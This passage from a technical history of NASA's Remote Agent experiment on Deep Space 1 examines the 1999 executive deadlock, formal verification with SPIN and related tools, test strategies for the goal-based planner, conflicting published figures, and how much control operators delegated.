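The unplanned problem came when it was time to start the ion engine. The engine responded correctly to one of the preparatory commands, but the Remote Agent never received the confirmation that its executive had to wait for. The executive therefore sent the engine no more commands and went on with the rest of the plan without the thrusting.

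Accounts of this problem became more specific over time. In June 1999, Nayak and colleagues wrote that supporting software had failed to confirm a change in the engine's state, and that the Remote Agent had been right to stop the start-up. Bernard and colleagues later reported that the confirmation was lost somewhere between the flight software and the RAX Manager, the program that passed messages to and from the Remote Agent. They never found the cause. They also put more emphasis on the resulting mismatch between the engine's actual state and the Remote Agent's estimate of it.

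The two descriptions are compatible because the executive acted sensibly on wrong information. The team had known that the Remote Agent was vulnerable to lost messages. If the flight software had resent its readings at regular intervals, the next one would have corrected the error, but the team had decided this was beyond the scope of the experiment. The mismatch was harmless, but it might not have been if a later activity had depended on knowing whether the engine was ready.

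The failure was in the interface, outside the goal layer. Lost data also caused trouble on the ground during the experiment. A display there called ExecView tracked the progress of each planned activity, but its designers had built it for debugging and had not allowed for gaps in the telemetry. When packets went missing, it sometimes showed the wrong plan status.

### What the 100% counted

By the team's count, the two runs together met 100% of the validation objectives. The missing thrust on the second run didn't lower the score because the Remote Agent had already started the engine on the first, and no objective required it to do so again. Nor did the failure to stop the engine lower the score. A deadlock delayed the team, but once the second run had demonstrated the remaining abilities, the list of objectives didn't show that the first run had ended early.

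Bernard and colleagues do not match each objective to an event in flight. For example, their chronology doesn't include the planner rejecting an asteroid for lack of time or the executive carrying out a plan made on Earth. Both were objectives and had been part of the 12-hour test that never flew.

All four equipment faults were simulated with false readings. The simulations were a fair test of whether the software's components could work together on a real spacecraft to diagnose a fault, repair it and make a new plan. They were an easier test of diagnosis than real faults, which may produce intermittent or contradictory readings, or may not resemble anything in the model. JPL's *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command* said at the start that the software was also ready for a set of real equipment failures, but the accounts of the flight do not record any.

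The Remote Agent also controlled only part of the spacecraft, described in JPL's *Autonomous Remote Agent* as "selected subsystems". It commanded the ion engine, the camera, navigation, attitude control and a series of power switches, while the ordinary flight software handled everything else. It had little freedom to turn the spacecraft, because the solar panels had to stay facing the Sun and the team had set up the goals so that the spacecraft would point either its main antenna at Earth or its camera at an asteroid. Livingstone's model included some equipment that the Remote Agent did not command, so that the Remote Agent could request an end to the experiment if that equipment entered a state the team had not planned for.

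The unplanned events were arguably a harder test than the simulated faults, and the results were mixed. The planner handled the unfamiliar asteroid file. An error in the executive stopped it completely, and only people could restart the experiment. After the lost message, the software kept running safely, but with a wrong estimate of the engine's state and without one of its planned activities.

### How long was it in control?

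Published figures for the length of the experiment range from 35 hours to four days. JPL's press release gives 29 hours for the first run and six for the second. The 29 hours match the time from the start at 11:04 on Monday to the halt at 4:10 on Tuesday, but they include the nine hours after the team noticed that the executive had stopped. The Remote Agent was therefore carrying out or preparing plans for at most about 20 hours of the first run, and about 26 hours in all.

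NASA's project page describes the software as running "for two days", which was the planned length of the first test. *Planning at 96 Million Kilometers from Earth* (Muscettola, 2000) gives four days, which matches the time from Monday's start to Friday's finish, including the days between the runs. An appendix to the report by Bernard and colleagues lists the first run as lasting 62 hours, from 5:00 on Monday morning until 7:00 on Wednesday evening. That contradicts the chronology in the same report, and the appendix may instead record the period set aside for collecting data.

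## Why did the executive deadlock, and why did testing miss it?

The executive deadlocked because a programmer had left a critical section out of its plan-execution code. A critical section marks code that other threads must not interrupt. Without it, the code had a race condition, an error that appears only when concurrent threads take their steps in a particular order. Testing missed the error because the threads never ran in that order during thousands of runs on the ground. They did on 18 May 1999, and the executive never sent the command to stop the ion engine.

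The error was in an engine, so reading the goals and the domain model would not have revealed it.

### A signal that arrived too early

Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, printed the faulty Lisp code with some names changed for confidentiality. They worked in a software verification group at NASA's Ames Research Center. The code is a short loop that one thread ran over and over. Paraphrased, it does this:

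```
repeat forever:
    if saved count = event 1's counter:
        sleep until another thread signals event 1
    saved count = event 1's counter
    do the work
    signal event 2
```

Threads in the executive used events to wake each other. A signal wakes any thread that is asleep and waiting for that event but has no effect on a thread that starts waiting later. Every signal therefore also adds one to the counter, so a thread that was busy when the signal came can see that the count has changed and skip the sleep.

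Thread A runs this loop. Thread B does the reverse, waiting for event 2 and signaling event 1. Suppose A's saved count and the counter are both 4. If B signals before A compares them, the counter rises to 5, and A detects the difference and carries on. If B signals after A has gone to sleep, the signal wakes A. The problem occurs when B signals in the brief gap between A's comparison and A's sleep.

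| Step | Thread A | Thread B | Event 1's counter | A's saved count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compares 4 with 4 and finds nothing new | Busy | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | Paused before it can sleep | Signals event 1, but no thread is asleep to hear it | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | Still paused | Finds nothing new on event 2 and sleeps | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | Resumes and sleeps | Asleep | 5 | 4 |

A would detect the missed signal if it compared the numbers again, but it can't do that until B wakes it. B is waiting for event 2, which A signals only after waking, so both threads sleep forever.

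Putting the comparison and the sleep in one critical section removes the error. B can then signal only before the comparison, in which case A will see the 5, or after A has fallen asleep, in which case the signal will wake it. The protection has to end at the moment A falls asleep, because otherwise B could never send the signal.

### The same mistake in 1997

The verification group had already found this pattern in another part of the executive two years before the flight. In April and May 1997, it examined some of the executive's code with SPIN, a model checker. A model checker automatically searches every state that a finite model of a program can reach. Pecheur's *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA* describes the basic method. The tool starts from the initial state and tries every possible next step, including a step by each thread that could move next. It records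 the states it has visited so that it doesn't search them again. If it reaches a state that breaks a stated requirement, it reports the steps that led there.

The group studied about 3,000 lines of Lisp that implemented the executive's own programming language, the Execution Support Language (ESL). It reduced these to a model of about 500 lines in SPIN's own input language, concentrating on the property locks with which tasks protected the conditions they depended on. The executive's programmers helped it choose two requirements:

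- A task must release all its locks before it ends.
- If a locked property fails, every task that relies on it must eventually stop.

The second requirement is a statement in temporal logic, □(*broken* → ◇*informed*). The box means "at all times" and the diamond means "now or at some later time".

The group found five errors. One broke the first requirement, three broke the second, and the last only made some code run twice. One of the errors was in how tasks released their locks. If a property failed while a task was releasing its lock, the thread that monitored the locks could interrupt the task, which would then end with the lock still in place. The programmers had protected everything against such interruptions except releasing the lock.

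One of the other three errors had the same form as the later flight bug. The monitoring thread checked the locks, compared event counters to see whether anything had changed since, and went to sleep if nothing had. It would miss a property that failed between the comparison and the sleep. This was less serious than the deadlock in flight, because any later change to the locks or to the executive's database would have woken the thread, which would then have found the problem. In the flight code, the only thread that could send another signal was also asleep. The group recommended putting the comparison and the wait in a critical section.

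Each SPIN search covered 3,000 to 200,000 states and took between half a second and 20 seconds. Building the model took two researchers six weeks. According to Havelund and Visser, in *Program Model Checking as a New Trend*, most of the difficulty came from understanding undocumented Lisp code with many layers of macros and translating it into a much less expressive language. They thought the whole exercise might have taken a day if the original programmer had done it with automatic translation. This estimate was untested, but it explains why the group spent the next few years building translators.

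Each error found in the model was also in the Lisp code, so the study was strong evidence that those errors existed. It was much weaker evidence about the rest of the code, because the researchers had simplified the program by informal judgment and included only a few tasks and properties. They acknowledge that they may have left out other errors. Havelund and Visser say the goal was to find errors, "not to prove complete correctness".

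### Why the mistake came back

Havelund and colleagues give two reasons why their study did not prevent the failure in flight. First, they had set out to evaluate model checking as a method, and had neither the assignment nor the resources to verify the whole executive. Second, the developers did not write the code that failed until after the study ended.

The best available explanation for why the developers repeated a mistake they had been told about comes from Erann Gat, who designed ESL and later changed his name to Ron Garret. In CoRecursive's *LISP in Space*, a 2022 podcast interview, he says the structure of the language was supposed to rule out race conditions and deadlocks, and he recalls a formal proof that it did. The proof assumed that programmers would use only the language's own constructs. A programmer Garret had hired to write part of the executive could not get the behavior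 he needed from them, so he called a lower-level Lisp function, and the guarantee no longer applied. Garret blames himself for not making the restriction clear.

In the published code, the loop reads the event's counter through the name `esl::event-count`. In Common Lisp, a double colon gives access to names that a package's author has not made public. One would expect to see it if the programmer was bypassing the language, but it doesn't prove that he was, because it also works for public names.

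Garret's account of the proof is harder to accept. In their published formal analysis of ESL, Havelund and colleagues looked for errors and found them in the code that implemented the language. Garret may have been thinking of the corrected model or of some other work. Either way, someone besides the hired programmer made this mistake, since the language's own monitoring thread had the same gap in 1997.

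Garret compares the arrangement to Rust, a newer programming language with safe and unsafe parts. Rust programmers have to mark unsafe code, so reviewers know where to look. ESL had no such marking, so its protection depended on every programmer knowing a rule that, by Garret's account, nobody had stated clearly.

Garret's memory of what happened next conflicts with the record. He says the team sent the stuck thread the event it was waiting for and the scenario then continued. This could have worked in principle, since one more signal in the example above would raise the counter to 6 and wake A, which would then wake B. But Bernard and colleagues report that the team stopped the run and met the remaining objectives in a new scenario three days later. Garret also remembers a round-trip signal time of an hour, when it was less than 15 minutes, and he admits he is hazy on the details. In *Lisping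 at JPL* (2002), he had written that the team was able to "debug and fix" the race condition while the software controlled the spacecraft. The team did write a fix, but never sent it to the spacecraft. Garret's account of how the language was meant to work deserves more weight than his chronology, because he designed the language and the story reflects badly on him.

### A weekend search for the bug

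The verification group heard on Tuesday 18 May that something had gone wrong and offered to help. On Friday morning, as the Remote Agent was starting its second run, the developers gave the group the executive's source code without saying where the error was. They wanted to see how long formal methods would take to find it.

The group decided to finish by Monday, when the developers would be back from mission control, and had no contact with them in the meantime. It split into two teams. The first read the code on Friday afternoon and picked out about 700 lines that looked suspicious. On Saturday it passed these to the second team and explained how the code was organized, but not which part it suspected. By Sunday morning the second team had written a small model in Java and run it through Java PathFinder, a tool the group had built to translate Java programs into SPIN's language. SPIN found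 the same deadlock that had occurred in flight.

Havelund and colleagues call this a "clean room" experiment, but the searchers had useful hints. They knew the failure involved a "handshaking" exchange between a planner process and an executive process. (Bernard and colleagues place both deadlocked threads in the executive, so this hint was not quite accurate.) More importantly, people on both teams recognized the pattern from 1997. Havelund and Visser later wrote that they discovered the error through code review and used Java PathFinder to confirm it.

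The experiment therefore shows that people who knew this kind of mistake could find it in unfamiliar code within two days, and that a tool could then check whether they were right. The check mattered because the first team wasn't sure that the 700 lines contained the error. The flight team found the cause sooner, by late Tuesday afternoon, but it knew the software and had data from the spacecraft. The experiment doesn't show that a model checker would have found the bug if someone had run it on the whole executive before launch.

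Once the team had a few suspect lines of code to concentrate on, writing the model took about two hours, compared with 12 person-weeks in 1997. They had to write it by hand because the executive was in Lisp and the automatic translator read only Java. The program's event counter could grow without limit, creating endless new states, so in the model it counted 0, 1, 2 and then returned to 0. The team had not proved that this shortcut would preserve every error. A later tool replaced the counters with true-or-false statements, such as "the saved count equals the event's counter", and used an automatic logic checker to ensure that the simplified program still covered everything the original could do.

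### Why thousands of ground runs missed it

A conventional test feeds the software a set of inputs and checks the outputs. If the software runs one step at a time, a test that passes once will pass again. Pecheur points out that with concurrent threads, the same inputs can lead to a different order of steps, so software that passes a test may still fail in the same scenario next time.

Two threads that each take ten steps can interleave in 184,756 orders, and three such threads in over 5 trillion. A tester cannot control which order a given run follows, but a model checker can. It also avoids most of the repetition, because many orders lead to the same state and it needs to explore each state only once. Two ten-step threads have just 121 combinations of positions, although the values of their variables can multiply that number.

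Repeating a test helps less than one might expect. Suppose the harmful order had a 1 in 5,000 chance of occurring each time the threads went through the loop. The chance of 3,000 passes without a deadlock would then be

(1 − 1/5,000)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

so a tester would be more likely than not to see nothing wrong. Even this calculation is generous to testing, because it treats every pass as an independent draw. The order in which threads run depends on the operating system and on what else the processor is doing. Repeated runs of similar scenarios on the same machine may have similar timing, and the harmful order may be far less likely there than in flight.

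Many of the ground runs used machines whose timing was quite unlike the spacecraft's. The Remote Agent team had six kinds of ground platform, from Unix workstations to a testbed with spare flight hardware. The workstations could run a scenario at up to 35 times real speed, but their simulator imitated little more than the flight software's messages and the delays in receiving them. The best testbeds ran only in real time, and many people needed them. On one, the team completed just ten tests in four weeks.

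Bernard and colleagues had a sensible reason to test mostly on the simpler machines. The Remote Agent used the same interfaces to the flight software on every machine and could receive the same range of responses, so they expected the results to carry over. That reasoning works for errors that depend on which response arrives. But the deadlock depended on exactly when one thread's signal arrived relative to another thread's next step, and there was no reason to expect that timing to carry over between machines.

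More time on realistic hardware might not have been enough either. Havelund and colleagues report that the error never appeared in over 300 hours of system-level testing on JPL's flight system testbed. They say that nobody had anticipated the conditions in which it occurred in flight, but they don't identify what was different about the timing that morning.

Testing did find many other bugs, 100 to 200 of them over 18 months in runs on the simpler testbeds, according to Havelund and colleagues. But the team aimed its formal tests mainly at the domain models and tested the engines as a side effect. It also had some reason to trust the executive, since ESL was older than the experiment and had caused very few problem reports. Bernard and colleagues still think it was reasonable to rely on code that had gone unchanged for years and had worked with many models, but the team mistakenly extended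 the same trust to newer code.

Such errors also occur in software that isn't goal-based. Havelund and Visser describe a similar case at Honeywell, whose engineers had missed an error that affected how DEOS, an operating system for aircraft, divided processor time between programs. US aviation rules for critical flight software require tests that exercise the conditions and decisions in the code very thoroughly, but Honeywell was concerned that even complete coverage would not guarantee correct time-sharing. The NASA group found the error with SPIN after three person-months, without knowing beforehand what it was.

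The limits of testing also help explain why the Deep Space 1 project declined to send the team's correction to the spacecraft. The project considered one night of tests too little to justify confidence. Running the corrected software without a deadlock would have proved very little about the correction, since the uncorrected software had run thousands of times without deadlocking. Any change to the executive might also have introduced a new error. The Remote Agent team had made similar choices. From January 1999, a board of its senior members reviewed every proposed change and rejected six of the last ten, often choosing to work around a known bug in flight rather than fly a fix it could not fully test.

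### Warning signs in successful runs

A run that ends well can still contain evidence of a race condition. *Model Checking Programs* describes an algorithm called Eraser, published in 1997, that looks for this evidence in a single ordinary run. For each variable that threads share, Eraser keeps a list of the locks that have protected it on every access so far. When a thread uses the variable, Eraser removes any lock that the thread does not hold. If the list becomes empty and threads are still changing the variable, no single lock protects it consistently, and Eraser issues a warning.

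In the published Java version of the flight bug, one thread holds the event's lock while it increments the counter, but another compares the counter with its saved copy without holding any lock. Eraser's list of locks for the counter would therefore become empty, revealing a problem even in a run where the signal arrived at a harmless time and no deadlock occurred.

The warning alone would not have diagnosed the error, because Eraser also raises false alarms and a programmer could have silenced this one by locking only the comparison, without closing the gap before the sleep. Visser and colleagues therefore used such warnings to choose which threads a model checker would concentrate on. Havelund and Visser report that this combination found the Remote Agent error in a Java translation of the code. They also tried a search that favored states in which more threads were blocked. It found the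 deadlock within seconds, whereas an exhaustive search of the same program ran out of memory. However, an error may remain even when the faster search finds nothing.

These tools came too late for Deep Space 1 and worked on Java rather than Lisp, but the 1997 study had shown that the general approach was available. Bernard and colleagues concluded that future teams should use formal methods to check the logic of their engines thoroughly. They conceded that this would be expensive, but argued that several missions could share the cost because the engine would stay the same. That argument works for code that does stay the same, but the Remote Agent's executive was still changing after its first formal check, and the bug that stopped it was in the part that nobody had checked.

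## What did explicit goals and models make easier to check?

The Remote Agent team had tested the faulty executive code only indirectly, because it focused its formal tests on the domain models. Explicit goals and rules made those models easier to test. Testers could vary the goals as inputs and turn the rules into an automatic check on every plan. Ordinary test engineering also helped a great deal, especially by limiting the resources that tests required. The most serious late problems in the planner were searches that ran out of time, which no check on finished plans could detect.

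### Goals as test inputs

Engineers often test conventional flight software by running every path through the code. Smith, Millar and colleagues (1999) considered this infeasible for software that had to respond to an immense number of situations (*Validation and verification of the remote agent for spacecraft autonomy*). The team instead tested variations of the scenario it expected to fly. The planner's input was a set of goals, a starting state and a few numbers such as the length of a turn, so a tester could create a new case by changing one of these, without writing out the commands that should result.

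Smith and colleagues describe the input with 20 parameters, including the plan's start time, the camera's state, the number of asteroids to photograph and the thrust level. Many had a very wide range, so a test engineer chose a few values for each, largely by intuition. Those values still allow about 30 billion combinations, including impossible ones.

The team selected test cases in two ways. In the "all-values" tests, each case differed in one parameter from a case that already worked, so if it failed, the tester knew which change was responsible. If parameter *i* has *vᵢ* values, this takes 1 + Σ(*vᵢ* − 1) cases. In the "all-pairs" tests, many parameters changed at once, and the team chose the cases so that every pair of values from different parameters appeared together at least once. One case covers many pairs, so the number of cases grows only with the logarithm of the number of parameters.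 The team had 119 all-values cases and 126 all-pairs cases, plus 22 for the planner's interfaces.

The test cases all stayed close to the expected scenarios. Smith and colleagues had high confidence in the planner near those scenarios and "very low confidence in other goal sets". They later calculated that all-pairs tests of the full range of goals would need only 175 cases if each parameter had three values, or 337 if each had five. Computer time was not the obstacle, since running the cases took about half a day of the 5.6 work-weeks needed for a round of planner tests. Updating and debugging the cases and test tools took three weeks, mostly because the planner's inputs kept changing, and reviewing the results took another week and a half.

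People also had to write the mission profiles by hand, which was difficult even though the goals were readable. Bernard and colleagues call it a "black art" that only one or two members of the team could perform. Specialists in the planner, the executive and Livingstone had also each written domain models of the whole spacecraft for their own engine, so anyone who wanted to know how the Remote Agent commanded the camera had to ask three people. Bernard and colleagues recommended that spacecraft engineers write the models themselves in future, and that operators get graphical timelines and automatic consistency checks for setting goals.

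### An automatic check on every plan

The declarative model helped most in checking the planner's output. Feather and Smith, in *Automatic Generation of Test Oracles*, describe a program that translated the planner's rules, more than 200 of them, into database queries. It then loaded each finished plan into the database and ran the queries. One rule required every idle period in the thrust schedule to end exactly when a period of thrust began. As a query it looks roughly like this:

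∀*x* (*Idle*(*x*) → ∃*y* (*Thrust*(*y*) ∧ *meets*(*x*, *y*)))

Every idle period must be followed immediately by a thrust period. To make a plan, the planner has to search through many possible arrangements, but the checker only has to examine one. A typical plan took about two minutes. The team used the checker on thousands of test cases, and when someone changed the planner's rules, rerunning the translator updated the checker. That would have been much harder if the rules had been scattered through procedural code.

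The checker also reported separately any rule that a plan satisfied only trivially, such as a rule about thrusting when the plan included no thrusting. Testers could then see which rules a plan had exercised.

If a rule in the model is wrong, a checker derived from that model will pass plans that follow it, and Smith and colleagues saw little point in validating the model against itself. The team therefore wrote a second, smaller set of requirements in formal logic and asked spacecraft engineers to review English translations, which they could judge without learning the planner's notation. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the requirements might still have been incomplete, or the translations wrong.

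The second description was useful even when everyone agreed on the requirement. The planner's language was so restricted that modelers sometimes had to split one obvious rule into several awkward ones. The database language could express the original rule directly, so the team could check whether the split rules had the intended effect.

The team also checked the commands that the Remote Agent issued in its normal scenarios. Software compared them with the flight rules, and engineers responsible for each part of the spacecraft reviewed the records. These checks were valuable but did not depend much on explicit goals, since engineers also check ordinary command sequences against flight rules.

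### Cheap simulators for most of the tests

Bernard et al. and Nayak et al. describe the test program as a pyramid, with many tests on simple machines at the bottom and a few on realistic hardware at the top. The table uses the teams' own names for their testbeds.

| Testbed | What it contained | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unix workstations | The Remote Agent team's own simulator | 269 planner tests, repeated for six releases |
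| Babybed | The same simulator, on a processor closer to the spacecraft's | More than 300, repeated for six releases |
| Papabed | A flight-type processor and the project's official simulators | 10, run once |
| Hotbench | Spare flight hardware | 10, repeated for two releases |
| DS1 Testbed | Spare flight hardware | 2, on the final release |

Four engineers working half-time designed, ran and analyzed all of these tests over six months. An automated tool ran the Babybed scenarios overnight and saved the results. The team used the Papabed mainly for the most likely and most damaging faults, and the two best testbeds for the normal scenarios and a handful of safety requirements. The Remote Agent could harm the spacecraft only by using too many resources or sending bad commands, so the team deliberately made the software use too much memory, processor time and radio bandwidth, for instance.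 A single command from the ground or from the fault protection software could disable the Remote Agent.

The pyramid relied on the Remote Agent's fixed interface with the flight software. Any well-separated program could have such an interface, whether or not it took goals. The pyramid suited the planner especially well, because the planner took in a problem and returned a plan almost independently of real-time events. The team repeated some of the Unix tests on the Babybed and got equivalent results.

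The separation between layers also helped when details of the flight software reached the team late, between February and April 1999. The team had to change the executive's models and interface code, but generally not the planner's model, which described the spacecraft more abstractly.

### How many bugs did the tests find?

Bernard and colleagues count 580 problem reports between April 1997 and April 1999. Of these, 233 were about the planner, 100 about the executive and 85 about Livingstone. The rest were about the interfaces, the simulator and the system as a whole. About 45% of the planner reports concerned its domain model, and under 10% concerned its engine. The other planner reports covered things like file formats, reminders and requests outside the experiment's scope, so not every report described a bug.

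The tests were better at finding errors in the models than in the engines, so these figures don't show that the engines were nearly free of errors. By Smith and colleagues' figures, the all-pairs and all-values cases found 88% of the known bugs that made the planner produce a wrong plan or no plan, but only half of the known interface and engine bugs.

Other published counts differ, partly because they measure different things:

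- Nayak and colleagues give 211 planner reports from the main testing period and 22 more from 1999, which add up to the same 233.
- They also say that the team found and fixed over 800 bugs in six months on the simplest testbeds, more than the formal total for two years. Developers often fixed bugs without filing a report, which probably explains much of the gap. Bernard and colleagues describe the same tests in nearly the same words but leave out the 800.
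- Smith and colleagues tabulate 193 planner bugs and classify 57 of them, or 30%, as engine bugs. Under 10% of 233 would be at most 23.

The last disagreement is the most important because it concerns how reliable the engine was. Smith and colleagues used four categories, while Bernard and colleagues used three. Of the 193 bugs, 84 (44%) were wrong plans or failures to find a plan, close to the 45% that Bernard and colleagues attribute to the model. If those categories roughly correspond, the sources agree about the model and differ over how many of the remaining problems to attribute to the engine. Neither source defines "engine" precisely enough to resolve that difference.

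Published counts of the planner tests differ. Bernard and colleagues report 269 tests. Smith and colleagues report 289, but the batches they list add up to 267.

### Searches that ran out of time

New planner problems kept appearing in early 1999, after the formal tests had ended. In the vast majority, the planner was working correctly but had to undo so many choices that it could not finish in time. A real fault in flight could easily have caused one of these failures, leaving the spacecraft safe in standby but without a plan.

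Part of the trouble was that the tests had assumed turns of at most 20 minutes, when real ones could take over an hour. Shortening the scenario from six days to two also removed the spare time between activities. With spare time, the planner could usually add an activity without disturbing the others, but now it often had to backtrack. Smith and colleagues describe the effect inconsistently, writing in one place that the new profiles exposed no new bugs and in another that the loss of spare time caused new failures to find a plan. Nayak and colleagues and Bernard and colleagues both support the second account.

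One problem depended on three quantities together: how long the ion engine took to start, how soon the next picture-taking window began, and how long the spacecraft took to turn from its thrust direction to the first asteroid. The team found it by luck during integration. All-pairs testing could easily miss it. If each quantity had three possible values, nine well-chosen tests would cover every pair of values but leave 18 of the 27 combinations untried, possibly including the harmful one. The real quantities were continuous, so the tester might not have chosen the harmful values at all.

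According to Bernard and colleagues, an equation relating the three quantities would have identified the dangerous cases. The domain model contained the information, but the test generator selected its cases without analyzing the model.

By then it was too late to rebuild the whole test suite, so the team adjusted the two-day scenario to avoid the harmful interactions and concentrated on one variable, the time at which a fault might force the Remote Agent to replan. A new plan might have to start at any of the 172,800 seconds in the two days. But plans that start a second apart usually contain the same activities in the same order, at slightly different times. The activities or their order change only at certain moments, such as when it becomes too late to fit in another activity.

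The developers used their knowledge of the model to identify 25 of these boundary times by hand, then wrote 88 tests for plans that started at, near or between them. Each test represented almost 2,000 possible start times. (Bernard and colleagues call this a reduction of more than four orders of magnitude, but it is a little over three.) The tests exposed two more bugs. From the results, the team estimated that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5% of start times, or about 14 minutes out of the two days.

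The 0.5% is the chance of failure only if a fault is equally likely at every moment. It also applies to only one scenario and assumes the developers found all the important boundaries. The team prepared contingency procedures in case the planner failed. Still, this was probably the best use anyone made of the explicit model in testing, because it let people work out where the planner's behavior would change before they chose the tests.

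Bernard and colleagues admit that no equivalent method yet existed for characterizing the Remote Agent's expected behavior outside the planned scenario, which made it hard to specify the limits within which it was guaranteed to act correctly. An engineer could read and agree with every rule even if two of them rested on conflicting assumptions that nobody had written down. Even small changes to the model took laborious analysis, so the team sometimes adopted a flight rule to keep a problematic situation from arising instead of changing the model.

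### Formal checks of the models

Engineers could use model checking to look for such conflicts without running the whole system. In *From Livingstone to SMV*, Pecheur and Simmons describe a program that automatically translated Livingstone's models for the model checker SMV. The program also translated any error trace back into Livingstone's terms, so engineers did not have to learn SMV. SMV represents sets of states as logical formulas instead of visiting each state separately.

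In one example, a valve can be open, closed, stuck open or stuck closed. A closed valve must have no flow, and a command to open it should change its mode unless the valve fails. The translator could generate standard questions, such as whether the valve can reach each mode. It could also check that exactly one of a mode's transition conditions holds at every step. If two hold at once, the model may require the valve to be in two modes next, and if none holds, the model is incomplete.

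Pecheur and Simmons translated the full Deep Space 1 model, which ran to several thousand lines, for model checking and found several minor bugs that extensive conventional testing had missed. The translation was much easier than in the SPIN study of the executive, because Livingstone's models already used a small number of categories and described how components reacted to commands, with little about the order of events. This is good evidence that a declarative model can be easier to verify than ordinary code.

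They did not check Livingstone's engine, which they expected users to trust as C programmers trust their compiler. Their method could show when the available readings were not enough to identify a fault, but it couldn't show that Livingstone would diagnose a fault correctly.

The planner's model was harder to translate because it contained continuous time. In *Verification of plan models using UPPAAL*, Khatib, Muscettola and Havelund converted planner rules into timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. In their small example, a rover drives to a rock, picks it up and returns. Each state variable becomes an automaton, and a rule that picking up the rock takes between 3 and 9 time units becomes a condition on a clock. The goal becomes a property to check, which is whether the rover can reach a state in which it has the rock. If it can, the model checker's trace is a plan. In principle,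 a second search program could therefore check the planner's engine as well as its model.

The conversion worked only for models of limited size and complexity. Khatib and colleagues considered complete planner models "much too complex" and proposed checking simplified versions. So formal verification worked for Livingstone's models but not for the full planner model, which had produced far more problem reports.

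In *Automated Testing of Planning Models*, Havelund, Groce and colleagues later handled a mission-sized model by ignoring exact times and keeping only the order of events. They translated models for ASPEN, the planner on NASA's Earth Observing One satellite, into SPIN's input language. Their approach could examine billions of possible plans, compared with the roughly 100 that people might inspect by hand.

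### Can a plan fit its model and still be wrong?

Havelund and colleagues give a small example of how a model checker can expose a missing rule. A rover drills into the ground, stores the results in a data buffer and sends them to a spacecraft overhead. They use SPIN to check the claim that no plan ever completes a transmission, so any counterexample is a plan. SPIN returns one in which the rover transmits before it has drilled anything. The plan satisfies every rule because none requires the buffer to be full before transmission.

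After Havelund and colleagues add the missing rule, SPIN finds no counterexample, which here means that the rover can no longer complete its task. The rover starts with 75 units of power and gains 25 by charging. Drilling and transmitting use 100, which would leave it at 0, and the model requires at least 10. They raise the starting power to 85 and the battery's capacity to 110, and SPIN then finds a sensible plan. A final check confirms that no plan transmits before drilling.

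SPIN could search every order of events, but people had to notice that the first plan was useless and decide what to check next. The missing rule is easy to see in a toy model, whereas to find it in a model with hundreds of rules, a reader would have to know which rule should be there.

A late ban prohibited switching off Deep Space 1's camera, but plans that broke the ban still satisfied the planner's model. Even with accurate inputs and a sound executive, a plan that is correct for its model is safe only if the model contains every requirement that matters.

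Recent research has strengthened the checks on planners, but these checks still depend on a correct model. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) addresses cases where a planner reports that no plan exists. A certificate for that answer would distinguish an impossible set of goals from a search that ran out of time. The Remote Agent's testers had to study search traces to tell the two apart. *Soteria* (2026) combines formally verified planning with run-time enforcement for agents built on large language models.

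Some researchers now also use language models to write the planning models, usually in PDDL, the standard input language for planners. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes using planners to check the resulting PDDL, and notes that established tools can validate a plan's steps and goals when the specification is correct. Getting the specification right is often the hard part, and if it is wrong, a planner can produce a plan that passes every formal check but solves the wrong problem. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that on a benchmark called Planetarium, most of the PDDL that language models wrote was valid in form, but only 24.8% to 34.2% of it correctly described the task. Newer language models may well do better.

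## Why did the operators hand over control?

The Remote Agent's developers expected the planner to fail at some start times, and they could not fully characterize its behavior outside the rehearsed scenario. The Deep Space 1 project let the Remote Agent control the spacecraft anyway, probably because a failure would have done little harm. By 1999 the Remote Agent was an optional experiment lasting a few days, and controllers could end it with one command. Rehearsals and ground displays also gave the operators some confidence in the software, though it is hard to tell how much.

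### From flight software to experiment

The project originally planned to rely on the Remote Agent far more heavily. In late 1995, a prototype steered a simulated spacecraft into orbit around Saturn despite various failures. Deep Space 1 then made the Remote Agent part of its core flight software, and Garret recalls that the agent was going to control the entire mission.

In March 1997 the project switched to flight software based on that of Mars Pathfinder, a lander then on its way to Mars, and reduced the Remote Agent to an experiment of at most six days during a quiet part of the cruise. The Remote Agent had by then cost about $5 million, according to Bernard and colleagues, and the experiment would cost another $3 million.

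Bernard and colleagues record the change without explaining it. In the CoRecursive interview, Garret attributes it mainly to delays in getting the components to work together. He says that teams from three institutions were involved, nobody was in charge of integration, and one component crashed a couple of dozen times a day, delaying work by ten minutes each time. He also thinks his own bluntness turned experienced spacecraft engineers against the project. Garret was only one participant, and his memory of the flight is unreliable, but the problems he describes have little to do with commanding by goals.

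The new status meant that the project had much less to lose. According to *DS1 Integrated Reports A*, "complete mission success" required tests of five named technologies, including the ion engine and the autonomous navigation system, plus any three of six others, one of which was the Remote Agent. Rayman reported that by 15 May 1999, tests of the other 11 technologies on board were all at least 85% complete. The project could therefore meet its technology requirement without switching on the Remote Agent.

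The change also separated the Remote Agent's developers from the flight team. The project told the developers to keep contact to a minimum, and the two teams had little between December 1997 and February 1999 apart from a review in September 1998. The flight team therefore had only about three months to get used to the software before it took control.

### Choosing how much to delegate

Operators had told the developers that they did not want full autonomy at all times. The Remote Agent therefore offered six levels of autonomy, which differed in how much work people on the ground did.

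| Level | What people supply | What the onboard planner does | What the executive does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Immediate commands | Nothing | Nothing |
| 2 | A command sequence | Nothing | Runs the sequence |
| 3 | A complete plan, as a script | Nothing | Carries out the plan |
| 4 | A complete plan, as goals | Confirms it and passes it on | Carries out the plan |
| 5 | A plan with some goals left open | Completes the plan | Carries out the plan |
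| 6 | Goals only | Makes the plan | Carries out the plan |

In the full design that Pell and colleagues describe, operators set the level of autonomy by how much detail they supplied, and they could vary it from one activity to the next. They might specify a risky maneuver step by step and leave the following month's cruise to the planner. They could also overrule a diagnosis. If a data recorder seemed to be wearing out, they could declare it unusable so that the planner would not schedule it, then declare it usable again for an important observation.

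Operators had more to check when they took tighter control. An operator could insert a file of commands into a plan, for example to jar loose a stuck solar panel with a fast turn. The planner had no information about what the file contained, so the operator had to make sure that the spacecraft would not be taking a picture during the turn. Commands sent for immediate execution ran alongside everything else without any constraint checking.

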